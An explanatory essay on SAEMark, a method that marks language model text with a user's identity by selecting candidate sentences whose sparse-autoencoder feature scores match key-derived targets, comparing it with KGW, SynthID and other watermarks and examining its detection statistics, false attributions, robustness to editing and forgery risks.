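# SAEMark: marking language model text with a user's identity by choosing among candidate sentences

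## What a text watermark does, and the parts SAEMark is built from

SAEMark is a method for marking text written by a language model so that the service's operator can later identify, from the text alone, which user requested it. A company might want this if it suspects that its product wrote a fake news story. It could search an archive of everything the product has generated, but it would then have to store all its users' texts. In *SAEMARK*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aim to identify the user without such an archive.

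A text watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that readers do not notice but that a detector can find with the right key. The key is a secret value from which the writing software and the detector derive the same pattern. A zero-bit watermark lets the detector determine only whether a text is marked (Yu and colleagues call this "single-bit"). A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user number. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 users. A crude way to get from zero bits to many is to give every user a separate key and have the detector try them all. SAEMark in effect does this. Yu and colleagues define the task as recovering a string of bits, but their detector goes through a list of candidate keys and returns the one that fits best, or none.

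A detector can flag an unmarked text or miss a marked one. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked texts that it flags, and recall is the share of marked texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that carry the mark, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 marked texts and 1 of 100 unmarked ones. Its FPR is 1%, its recall 90%, its precision about 99% and its F1 about 94%. All of these depend on the score above which the detector flags a text. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR, doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

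### KGW: counting green tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, out of a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, step in between the logits and the draw. Their scheme, KGW for short, does the following at every position:

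1. Hash the preceding token (or several of them), which gives a number that looks random but always comes out the same, and seed a random number generator with it.
2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which takes a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. Add a constant bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Turn the new logits into probabilities and draw the token as usual.

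A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², about 7.4. If green tokens hold half the total probability, the bonus raises their share to 88%. A red word that the model was 99% sure of still has a probability of 93%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack", which an outright ban on red tokens could forbid. The mark therefore builds up mainly where the model has a real choice of words, which makes predictable text, especially program code, hard to watermark.

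Detection does not need the language model. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text. Text written without knowledge of the lists should contain about γT of them. The z-score measures how far the count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has an expected count of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens has z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, for which they give a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so this text would count as marked. In their trial at this length, texts generated with a bonus of 2 averaged 159.5 green tokens.

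The false positive figure assumes that the colors behave like independent coin flips, which is not true of repeated text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article that keeps repeating the name could collect enough green tokens to look marked. To avoid this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count each repeated pair only once.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) classifies KGW as a zero-bit scheme. The green count shows that someone used the lists, but it does not contain a user number.

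### SynthID: a tournament among tokens

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark, is also zero-bit. It changes how the next token is drawn instead of adding a bonus to the logits. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) concisely describes the mechanism.

The key and the last few tokens (four, in that paper's experiments) together assign a random bit, 0 or 1, to every candidate token, with a fresh set of bits for each layer of a tournament. The entrants come from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. Entrants meet in pairs. A token with bit 1 beats a token with bit 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners go on to the next layer, where new bits apply, and the last survivor becomes the next token of the text. Three layers need eight entrants. The experiments in the paper use 31 layers, which would mean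 about two billion, so in practice one computes the winner's distribution directly. If p(w) is the probability of token w before a layer, g(w) its bit, and r the total probability of all tokens with bit 1, then after the layer

p′(w) = p(w) × (1 + g(w) − r)

The detector recomputes the bits of each token in the text and adds them up. A token in unmarked text has 15.5 ones out of 31 bits on average. Tokens that won a tournament tend to have more ones.

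The main advantage of this design is that it can be "non-distortionary", meaning that every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it when averaged over the random seeds. For example, if there are two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, one layer lowers A to 0.36 when A's bit is 0 and B's is 1. When the bits are reversed, A rises to 0.84. When the bits are equal, which happens in half of all cases, A stays at 0.6. The four possible cases are equally likely, so A's average probability is still 0.6. KGW does not preserve this average. With a bonus of 2 and independent colors, A's average probability is about 0.57, because the bonus raises the weaker token more than the stronger one.

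*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorems, which concern a single token, for one layer and for many. Over a whole text, the property fails if the same context occurs twice, because the same seed then favors the same tokens again. The usual fix, repeated context masking, skips the watermark at any position whose context has already occurred.

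KGW and SynthID both need control over how the model samples its tokens. The company that runs the model has that control, but a business building on another company's closed model can only send a prompt and get finished text back. The business may not even be able to check for the model owner's watermark. Google has told developers on its forum that there is no public tool for verifying SynthID in text from its hosted Gemini models, and that the open-source detector works only for models people host themselves, with their own keys.

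### Choosing among drafts

Such a customer can still embed a watermark by asking the model for more than one answer. The customer has the model write several drafts of the next sentence with ordinary settings, computes a number for each draft, and keeps the draft whose number best matches the key. Every draft is the model's unaided output, since nobody changes the logits. The drawback is that most of the generated text is discarded.

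Earlier watermarks also work by sampling text and selecting which samples to keep. SemStamp (Hou and colleagues, 2023) maps each sentence to a point in a space of meanings, uses the key to choose which regions of that space are valid, and redraws the sentence until it lands in one. WaterMax (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) has the model write several versions of a passage and keeps the one that gives the strongest result on the detector's test. Bahri and Wieting's watermark (2024) is for black-box models, where only the output is visible. It uses the key to assign random numbers to short runs of tokens, scores candidate continuations with those numbers, and keeps the one with the highest score.

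Yu and colleagues call SAEMark "a fundamentally different approach", which is fair compared with KGW but much less so compared with these three. They object that black-box methods like Bahri and Wieting's rely on surface statistics or need auxiliary models, and do not directly address multi-bit messages at scale. The point about auxiliary models is a little awkward, since SAEMark needs one too. They also class SemStamp as one of the "syntactic" methods that fail to carry over to other languages, an odd label for a scheme that works on sentence meaning.

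SAEMark adds a different way to choose among candidate drafts. It computes a number from the internal features of a small separate model, the anchor model, as that model processes each draft. It then compares the number with a target value that the key sets for each unit of text, which is a sentence or a block of code. A target on a continuous scale carries more information than a yes-or-no test of whether a sentence is valid, and a sequence of ten such targets can serve as a signature for one user among many.

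Selecting among candidate sentences changes the distribution of the model's output. The model could have produced any of the sentences, but the choice among fifty drafts is not random, so for a given key some kinds of sentence come up more often than they otherwise would. In their earlier preprint of *SAEMark*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues incorrectly describe selection as preserving the model's original output distribution. SynthID's guarantee about averages does not apply to this procedure. Experiments would be needed to determine whether readers would notice any difference.

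### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single activation rarely has a recognizable meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that converts this list into a longer one in which only a few entries are nonzero at once. These entries, called features, often respond to something recognizable. Yu and colleagues mention one for Python function definitions and one for the color blue. Researchers built SAEs to study how language models work internally.

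An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds an offset, and sets to zero whatever does not clear a threshold. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features that remain. Yu and colleagues give the training objective as

loss = ‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where h stands for the activations, f for the features and Dec for the decoder. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute feature values times a constant λ, punishes the network for using many features, and pushes most of them to zero.

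SAEMark trains nothing of its own. It takes a ready-made SAE from Gemma Scope, an open collection by Google DeepMind, and applies it to layer 20 of Gemma-2B. For each token some 2,000 activations go in and 16,384 features come out, of which at most 5%, or about 800, are active. (The preprint gives 2,048 activations, the width of the first Gemma-2B. Gemma Scope belongs to the successor, Gemma 2, so that is probably the model they used.)

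The anchor model can be different from the model that writes the text, which in the main experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to the project page for *SAEMark* (2025), two properties make the features usable for a watermark. They are deterministic, meaning the same text always gives the same features, so a detector can recompute them later without the prompt or access to the model that wrote the text. They also vary from draft to draft, so the method can use them to choose among drafts. Yu and colleagues add that the same features respond to equivalent concepts in different languages, so they expect one scheme to work in both English and Chinese.

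The labels people give to features, such as "the color blue", don't have to be correct, because SAEMark doesn't use them. It only needs the feature values to behave regularly. From the values for a whole sentence, it computes a single number called the Feature Concentration Score.

### The paper and its versions

The work exists in several versions that differ in substance. The earliest is an undated preprint on Zhuohao Yu's website, which seems to be from May 2025. It is by Yu, Xingru Jiang, Weizheng Gu, Chang Gao, Yidong Wang, Shikun Zhang and Wei Ye, all at Peking University. It presents SAEMark as a way to identify users. Each user has a private key and a public key computed from it by hashing, and anyone is supposed to be able to check a text with the public key alone. But the public key generates the targets, so anyone who can check the mark can also compute the targets they would need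 to forge it.

The August 2025 arXiv version has a new subtitle about multi-bit watermarking and no longer lists Gao as an author. It replaces the pair of keys with a single key that the verifier holds. In this version, Yu and colleagues say they do not claim the mark is unforgeable once keys are known. They also add a comparison with Waterfall, another multi-bit watermark.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2025 main track. The conference version, *SAEMark* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), returned to the preprint's title, *Steering Personalized Multilingual LLM Watermarks with Sparse Autoencoders*, and added Qingsong Wen as an author. Its abstract is more modest than the one from August, replacing "theoretical guarantees" with "theoretical worst-case analysis" and "superior detection accuracy" with "strong watermarking performance". A revised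 arXiv version followed in January 2026.

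## Writing the mark: from key to chosen sentences

SAEMark builds a text sentence by sentence, matching each one to a target derived from the user's key. With the settings that Yu and colleagues use, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Seed a random number generator with the key and draw ten targets from the range in which ordinary sentences score.
2. Give the language model the prompt and the text so far, and sample 50 candidates for the next sentence, each at most 20 tokens long.
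3. Run the anchor model on each candidate and compute the candidate's Feature Concentration Score (FCS) from the SAE features at layer 20.
4. Append the candidate whose score is closest to the target, and go back to step 2 for the next sentence.
5. After ten sentences, check whether the scores and the targets cover nearly the same range. If they don't, discard the whole text and start again from the prompt, for up to 15 attempts.

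The anchor model processes each candidate by itself, without the prompt or the earlier sentences, so that the detector can repeat the calculation.

In an example from the preprint, the text opens with "Let's talk about time traveling" and the next target is 0.172. Three candidate sentences score 0.156, 0.052 and 0.268. The first, which says that time travel remains theoretical, is closest to the target, so it is added to the text. The numbers are only illustrative; almost no real sentence would reach the example's later target of 0.324.

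The limit of 20 tokens is strange because it comes to about 15 English words, and many ordinary sentences are longer. If a candidate stops in the middle of a sentence, a detector that splits the text at full stops will produce different units from the ones the software scored. The preprint doesn't explain how the procedure handles this.

### The alignment check

The check in step 5 consists of two filters. Write τ for the targets and γ for the scores of the chosen sentences. The range filter requires

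0.95 < (γmax − γmin) / (τmax − τmin) < 1.05

so the scores must spread about as widely as the targets. The overlap filter requires at least 95% of the targets to lie between the lowest and the highest score. The detector later applies the same two filters to rule out keys that do not fit.

With ten sentences, the overlap filter requires all ten targets to lie inside the range of the scores, because nine out of ten is only 90%, too few to pass. If the targets run from 0.10 to 0.19, for example, at least one sentence must score 0.10 or less and another 0.19 or more. The range filter also requires that the scores extend beyond the targets by less than 0.0045 in total, counting both ends.

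At each end, the nearest candidate is about equally likely to fall just outside the target or just inside it, and the check requires a value outside at both ends. So roughly three attempts in four should fail even when every sentence comes very close to its target. A sentence with a neighboring target sometimes overshoots enough to make an attempt pass, but the limit on overshooting makes other attempts fail. The preprint doesn't give the average number of attempts per text, but four seems a reasonable guess, and perhaps a low one.

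Each new attempt uses fresh candidates but the same targets, since the key has not changed. If all 15 attempts fail, the software still returns a text. A comment in the preprint's pseudocode calls this the "best attempt", but the code as written keeps no record of earlier attempts and returns the last one, which has failed a check that the detector will repeat.

### The Feature Concentration Score

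The FCS measures how much of a sentence's SAE activation falls on a few leading features. The software finds the strongest feature for each token, ignoring a fixed set of very common ones, and collects these features in a set S. It then adds up the activation of the features in S over all tokens and divides by the total activation:

FCS = (Σₜ Σᵢ∈S φₜ,ᵢ) / (Σₜ ‖φₜ‖₁)

Here φₜ,ᵢ is the value of feature i at token t, and ‖φₜ‖₁ is the sum of all feature values at that token.

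Take a sentence of three tokens and an SAE with only four features, the fourth of which is on the list to ignore:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 (ignored) | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Feature 1 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Feature 2 |
| Token 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Feature 1 |

S contains features 1 and 2. Their values add up to 16 and all the values in the table add up to 22, so the score is 16/22, or 0.73. Feature 4 cannot be in S, but its values still count in the total.

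Real scores are much lower, because hundreds of features are active at each token and S holds at most one per token. In the preprint's worked example, "Would you be able to travel through time", the eight tokens have seven different leading features, which account for 7.87 of a total of 61.9, giving a score of about 0.13. Yu and colleagues found an average score of 0.142, with a standard deviation of 0.029, across 1,000 sentences that a language model generated from C4, a collection of English web text. Two statistical tests did not reject a normal distribution (p = 0.113 and p = 0.730), so the bell curve is a reasonable approximation.

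The August version describes the procedure for any numerical feature of a text, not just the FCS, and converts scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so that targets mean the same thing throughout. One way is to use percentiles, which would convert the average score of 0.142 to 0.5 and a score of 0.200, two standard deviations above the average, to 0.98.

The list of features to ignore, which the paper calls the background mask, contains every feature that occurs in more than 60% of samples. Many of these respond to punctuation or basic grammar. Without the mask, these features would be the strongest in nearly every sentence, and the score would depend mostly on them. When Yu and colleagues removed the mask, the detector's AUC fell from about 1.0 to 0.85.

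The mask may not account for all of that difference. Removing it also changes which scores are typical, and the preprint does not mention remeasuring the average and moving the targets to match. Badly placed targets alone do similar damage. In a separate experiment with the mask in place, targets centered on 0.20 gave an AUC of 0.84, while targets centered on 0.30 gave 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Candidates that score near 0.30 hardly exist, so the software cannot select them.

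The formula also ties the score to sentence length. Token 1 in the table alone would have 5 of its 8 units of activation in S. In the full sentence it has 6, because token 2 adds feature 2 to S, and a feature in S counts at every token. Each further word can enlarge S but never shrink it, so longer sentences should tend to score higher. A high target may therefore partly select for length.

Yu and colleagues do not report how much worse detection gets if a simpler number, such as the sentence's length in words, replaces the FCS. Their ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component at a time, cover the mask, the alignment check and the placement of the targets, but they all keep the FCS. It is therefore unclear how much the sparse autoencoder contributes. A simpler statistic would avoid running a second language model on every draft.

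### How likely a close candidate is

The theoretical part of the paper asks how many candidates the software needs. Let p be the probability that a single candidate scores within 10% of the target. If the candidates are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The value of p depends on the target. Yu and colleagues consider targets within two standard deviations of the average, from 0.084 to 0.200, and treat 0.200 as the worst case. A candidate for that target must score between 0.18 and 0.22, a range that contains about 9.1% of a normal distribution with their average and standard deviation. With 50 candidates, the chance that at least one scores in that range is 99.17%, which they give as the lower bound for a single sentence.

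But the upper edge is not the worst case. The tolerance is 10% of the target, so it shrinks as the target does. At the lower edge, 0.084, a candidate has to land between 0.0756 and 0.0924, a window less than half as wide at the same distance from the average. Only about 3.3% of candidates do so:

| Candidates | Chance of a hit, target 0.200 | Chance of a hit, target 0.084 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 28% |
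| 20 | 85% | 48% |
| 50 | 99% | 81% |

So under the paper's own assumptions, the correct lower bound for 50 candidates is 81%. The mistake matters less in practice because most targets lie nearer the middle of the range, where 50 candidates almost always include a close one. If the targets follow the same bell curve as the scores, cut off at two standard deviations, all ten sentences come within 10% of their targets in about 97% of attempts. If the targets are spread evenly over the range, the figure is about 91%.

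The experiments may also have used easier targets. The preprint's ablation lists a default mean of 0.13 and standard deviation of 0.02, while the derivation uses 0.142 and 0.029. With the ablation's values, the lowest target is 0.09, and at least one of 50 candidates hits it about 93% of the time.

I would worry more about the assumption of independence, or rather about what the standard deviation of 0.029 describes.

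It comes from 1,000 sentences from different texts. The 50 candidates in one step all continue the same text, at a temperature of 0.7. The software divides the logits by the temperature before it computes probabilities. A value below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, so the candidates resemble one another more. If their scores varied only half as much around the same average, the chance of a hit at the upper edge would drop from 99% to about 20%. The preprint does not report how much the candidates for a single sentence vary.

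The bound is in any case a poor guide to detection. With ten candidates per sentence, ten targets at the upper edge would all get a hit less than 1% of the time, yet the detector does well with ten candidates. These are the results from the August version, with the number of tokens the model has to generate for a text of 200 tokens:

| Candidates per sentence | F1, English | F1, Chinese | Tokens generated per attempt |
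|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.8% | 83.6% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 2,000 |
| 20 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 4,000 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 10,000 |

In that version, the authors credit the mask and the alignment check for results better than the theory predicted. A simpler explanation is that the detector needs the scores to rise and fall with their targets, but doesn't need every score to be within 10% of its target. Ten candidates offer enough choice for that. Going from 10 candidates to 50 takes five times as much computation and adds less than two points of F1, so 10 looks like the more sensible setting for most uses.

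### Cost and access

At the main setting of 50 candidates, the model generates up to 10,000 tokens per attempt to produce a 200-token text. Fifteen attempts raise the maximum to 150,000 tokens, while four would raise it to 40,000. The anchor model must also process all of these tokens. KGW generates the 200 tokens once, with little extra work.

The August version nevertheless lists SAEMark as faster, with a latency of 1.00 against 3.24 for KGW and 1.06 for Waterfall. These figures reflect differences in server software as much as differences between the watermarks. Because SAEMark changes nothing inside the model, it could run on TGI, an optimized inference server that generates many candidates in parallel and processes their shared opening only once. TGI has no efficient implementation of watermarks that change the logits, so KGW ran without these advantages. The authors acknowledge this,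 and also that some of the slower methods need less computation in theory, but they still regard the difference as a practical advantage.

That is fair for someone who has to choose among today's tools and has idle graphics processors, but it would not hold against a good implementation of KGW on the same server. A customer who pays a provider by the token would still pay for all the discarded drafts, however quickly they arrived.

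The retries also delay the output. An attempt can fail after its tenth sentence, so a chat service cannot show the user the first sentence until the whole text has passed the check.

Yu and colleagues write on the project page that SAEMark "works with any LLM through API calls", where an API is the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives text. They do not mention there that the procedure needs a particular kind of call. From the second sentence on, the customer's software has to send the model a partial answer to continue. A plain text-completion interface allows this, but a chat interface does so only if the provider lets the caller supply the beginning of the model's reply.

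If the provider does not allow that, the customer could paste the text so far into a new prompt and ask for one more sentence. The model would be answering a different request from the user's, and might repeat itself, end too early or add a remark about the task. The published experiments do not test this workaround. They use open models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers could run on their own server to continue a text from any point.

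## Reading the mark: naming the user, false alarms and edited text

To find out which user a text belongs to, the detector needs only the text, the anchor model with its SAE, and a list of candidate keys. Yu and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. Split the text into sentences, or a program into blocks of code, and compute the Feature Concentration Score of each.
2. Take a key from the list and regenerate its targets, one for each sentence.
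3. Apply the alignment check, which rejects the key unless the scores and the targets cover nearly the same range.
4. Test whether the scores rise with the targets, and keep the key if the result is statistically significant.
5. After trying every key, return the one with the strongest result. If no key is left, call the text unmarked.

The preprint has the clearest account of step 4. There, Yu and colleagues fit a straight line, γ = βτ + ε, to the scores γ and the targets τ, and test whether the slope β is greater than zero. The test statistic depends only on the number of sentences n and the correlation r between scores and targets:

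t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

At SAEMark's usual significance level of 0.05, a ten-sentence text needs t above 2.31, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.63. The August version mentions only "Student's t-test", which more often means a comparison of two averages. That comparison could not distinguish one key from another, because every key's targets have about the same average.

In the following made-up example, a text of five sentences is tested against three keys:

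| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 | Alignment check | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.098 | 0.151 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.139 | | |
| Key A | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.140 | pass | above 0.99 |
| Key B | 0.143 | 0.112 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.130 | pass | −0.75 |
| Key C | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.135 | fail | 0.98 |

Key B's targets span the right range but are in the wrong order. Key C's targets rise and fall with the scores but span only half the range. The detector returns key A.

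The message in a SAEMark text is the identity of the key that fits, so reading 10 bits means trying 2¹⁰ = 1,024 keys, and each additional bit doubles that number. Trying more keys adds little computation, because the anchor model processes the text only once and the rest is arithmetic on ten numbers per key. Even a million keys would be manageable, but with that many, a wrong key may fit by accident.

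### False matches

Suppose each key has a 1% chance of matching an unmarked text. With 1,024 keys, about ten will match on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or 99.997%. The detector would then attribute practically every human-written text to some user. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per key has to be about 1 in 100,000. If the detector relied on the t-test alone, a ten-sentence text would need a correlation of about 0.95, or 0.99 if there were a million keys. Longer texts can have a much lower correlation, such as 0.80 for twenty sentences and 1,024 keys.

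The alignment check also reduces false alarms. Its result doesn't depend on the order of the sentences, while the correlation depends heavily on it, so the two pass rates roughly multiply. If the targets follow the same bell curve as ordinary scores, about 3 wrong keys in 1,000 should pass the check on a ten-sentence text. At the preprint's usual threshold of 0.05, 1 in 40 of those would also pass the t-test, or about 8 in 100,000 keys overall. An unmarked text would then have roughly an 8% chance of being attributed to a user when there are 1,024 users, and about a 50% chance when there are 8,192. These are rough estimates, and the narrower targets listed in the preprint's ablation would lower both. But an operator who wants to accuse people on this evidence needs a stricter threshold. Requiring a correlation of about 0.8, together with the alignment check, would reduce the risk at 1,024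 users to 1%.

Yu and colleagues neither describe a correction for the number of keys nor report how often an unmarked text is attributed to a user. Their main results, at a false positive rate of 1%, are all for what they call the single-bit setting, in which the detector decides only whether a text carries the mark. Those results are of little use for estimating the risk that an innocent user on a long list will be wrongly named.

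Yu and colleagues remark in the preprint that requiring 8 of 10 sentences to match raises accuracy to 99% at 1,024 users, "with minimal false attributions", but they do not define a match or put a number on "minimal". If this requirement is added to the existing tests, it can only eliminate keys, so it can improve accuracy only by eliminating wrong ones. In that case, most of the errors under the normal rule would have been false attributions, which are worse than failures to identify anyone.

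### How many users ten sentences can distinguish

In the experiments with many users, each text has ten sentences. Yu and colleagues report over 90% accuracy at 10 bits and 75% at 13 bits, or 8,192 users. In the preprint, the 75% is for English, and the figure for Chinese is 65%. The preprint is also inconsistent about where accuracy stays above 90%, with a limit of 1,024 users in the text and 512 in a figure caption. Guessing at random among 8,192 users would be right about once in 8,000 tries, so the mark carries a lot of information, but a quarter of English texts are still matched to the wrong user or to none.

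In the preprint's ablation of the alignment check, accuracy at 8,192 users is 88% with the full check, although the condition looks the same as the one that gave 75%. Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Accuracy is nearly 80% with looser limits, which let the ratio of the ranges vary from 0.8 to 1.2 and require only 80% of the targets to lie inside the range of the scores. Without either filter, it is 64.2%. It makes sense that the filters raise accuracy, because the writing software retries until a text passes the check for its own key. The filters therefore rarely eliminate the right key from an unedited text, but they eliminate most of the wrong ones.

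The large drop in accuracy as users are added is harder to explain. A longer list adds wrong keys that might beat the right key, but it doesn't change the right key's own result. If the scores in a marked text had a correlation of 0.98 with their targets, a given wrong key would do better about once in 3 million tries, and even 8,192 keys would reduce accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In many of the test texts, the scores must have correlated much less closely with their targets. As mentioned earlier, this could happen if the candidates for a sentence resemble one another too much, or if the detector splits the text in different places than the writing software did.

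### Changing words

Yu and colleagues edited marked texts in three ways. They deleted random words, replaced words with synonyms, and replaced words with synonyms chosen to fit the context. The preprint gives these AUC values:

| Share of words edited | Deletion | Synonyms | Context-aware synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.992 |
| 10% | 0.858 | 0.871 | 0.976 |
| 15% | 0.802 | 0.776 | 0.953 |

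With context-aware synonyms, the AUC is still 0.823 when half the words have changed. The deletion figures come from a modified procedure that preserves the structure of the text. With ordinary random deletion, the AUC is lower, 0.901 at 5% deletion and 0.825 at 10%.

An AUC of 0.95 is compatible with almost any recall at a false positive rate of 1%. If 5% of unmarked texts score above every marked text and the rest score below, the AUC is 0.95, but the detector finds no marked texts at that rate. If 90% of marked texts score above every unmarked text and the other 10% look unmarked, the AUC is also 0.95, but the detector finds 90% of marked texts. In an intermediate case, where the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the table's AUC values for deletion would give a recall of about 49% at 5% editing, 21% at 10% and 13% at 15%.

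A different sentence watermark, presented in *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), has such a gap in practice. Its AUC is at least 0.97 in every test, but its recall at 1% FPR is as low as 72.9%. Identifying one user among a thousand requires an error rate per key far below 1%, so AUC is even less informative for that task. Yu and colleagues do not report how often SAEMark's detector still names the right user after the text is edited.

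It is also unclear how these results account for the alignment check. Each sentence is scored separately, which is a strength because a changed word affects only the score of its own sentence. But the check depends on the lowest and highest scores and allows them to vary very little, so a small change to either extreme sentence can make the text fail. If sentences have 15 words, deleting 5% of all words removes a word from at least one of the two extreme sentences in nearly four out of five texts. An AUC requires a graded score for every text, and Yu and colleagues do not explain what score they gave to texts that fail the check. If they left the check out, the table describes a less strict detector than the published one.

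### Rewriting and translation

In the August version, Yu and colleagues write that SAE features give "inherent robustness against paraphrasing attacks". Their evidence is the word-level editing above. They do not test translation or a full paraphrase, in which another model rewrites the whole text, and they do not test any competing watermark on the same edits.

A good reason to doubt the claim is that the FCS measures how concentrated the activation is, not what the sentence is about. SAEMark works only because different ways of continuing the same text get different scores. A paraphrase is another way of writing the sentence, so it can get a different score too, and nothing in the method keeps that score near the target. The drafts differ in content as well as wording, so a close paraphrase might change the score less than a new draft would, but only an experiment could determine how much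 less.

Other watermarks do badly under such rewriting. Huo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite marked texts based on BookSum, a collection of material about books, and then measured recall at 1% FPR. These are their results for texts by a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters:

| Watermark | Unedited | Rewritten | Rewritten with different words | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
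| KGW | 100.0% | 64.0% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| SynthID | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| SAMark | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |

SAEMark was not in the comparison, so it might do better or worse than KGW and SynthID here.

For translation, Yu and colleagues point to features that respond to the same concept in several languages. Their experiments test English and Chinese separately, marking and detecting each text in the same language. This is evidence that the procedure works in both languages, but not that a mark made in English survives translation into Chinese. In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found that existing multilingual watermarks lose their robustness when someone translates the text into a language with less training data. They attribute this to how those watermarks group vocabulary words by meaning, which SAEMark does not do.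 Their remedy is to search 133 languages for the back-translation that best restores the mark, which raised the AUC by 0.23 on average. It may help SAEMark less, because back-translation usually changes a sentence's wording and therefore its score.

### Adding, dropping and moving sentences

SAEMark's detector matches sentences to targets by position, so it compares the fourth sentence with the fourth target. If someone adds an introductory sentence to the made-up example, the detector compares every original sentence with the target after its own. If the new sentence scores 0.130 and the sixth target is 0.110, the correlation for the right key drops from above 0.99 to −0.26.

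Dropping the first sentence does the same damage in the other direction, and so does quoting a passage from the middle. Cutting or adding text at the end leaves the other sentences in place, but it can still make the text fail the alignment check if it removes an extreme sentence or adds a new one. People often make these edits with no intention of hiding where the text came from. KGW's mark survives excerpts and additions better because its green lists depend on neighboring tokens, so most green tokens in a quoted passage stay green.

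A detector could try several starting positions for each key. That would recover many excerpts, but trying ten positions also gives ten times as many chances of a false match. This method would not help when someone has rearranged the sentences.

Two watermarks from 2026 do not depend on sentence order. In SAMark, the key defines a few directions (two in the experiments) in a space of sentence meanings. For each text, the software picks one side of each direction at random and keeps only sentences that fall on the chosen sides. The detector infers the chosen sides from where most sentences fall, then tests whether the text leans toward them more than ordinary text does.

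*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) modifies SemStamp, which accepts a sentence if its meaning falls in a valid region. SemStamp's valid regions depend on the previous sentence, while the modified version, SwordStamp, uses the same regions throughout a text and counts the hits. SwordStamp also cuts long sentences into shorter units where the meaning changes most, so the detector can often recover nearly the same units after someone joins or splits sentences. The paper applies the same changes to a variant called k-SemStamp. When attackers rewrote text without access to the detector or the key, the share of documents that lost the mark but kept their content was 22.5 percentage points lower than with the original k-SemStamp. The changes lowered text quality by 4.4 points.

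Ignoring the order of sentences can cause false alarms. When a text stays on one topic, many of its sentences fall in the same few regions, and if those happen to be valid, an unmarked text can look marked. Diaa and colleagues compensate by raising the detection threshold, which can make the detector miss some marked texts. They point out that SAMark has a similar problem, since any text whose sentences cluster on one side gets a high score.

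SAEMark cannot adopt this solution directly, because both designs are zero-bit, while SAEMark identifies a user by the order of high and low scores. All keys draw their targets from the same range, so without the order, ten targets from one key look much like ten from any other. To work without order, SAEMark would have to derive each target from something in the sentence that survives rewording, and would still need enough variety to distinguish a thousand users.

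### Forging a user's mark

Anyone who has a user's key can compute the targets, generate drafts with any language model, and choose sentences that match. The detector would then attribute the text to that user. In the preprint the keys were public, so anyone could have done this. In the August version only the verifier holds the keys, and Yu and colleagues leave preventing such forgery to later work. Their stated goals still include stopping anyone from working out a key from marked texts, or from combining several keys to remove or forge a mark, but they neither prove nor test that their method achieves this.

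Even with secret keys, the operator has to keep the whole list, because the detector needs it. A dishonest employee, or an outsider who obtained a leaked copy, could use the list to frame any user. The keys must also be hard to guess. In the preprint's illustration, the private key is "User-12345" and the public key is its hash. If an operator copied this literally, anyone who knew the hash function and a user's number could work out that user's targets. Long random keys avoid this problem, even when there are only 1,024 of them.

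Keeping the key secret makes it harder to resolve a dispute when a user denies having requested a text. An independent expert needs the key to check the match, but once the key is disclosed, a match in any text that surfaces later is weak evidence. The operator could retire the key after each dispute or have a trusted third party run the detector.

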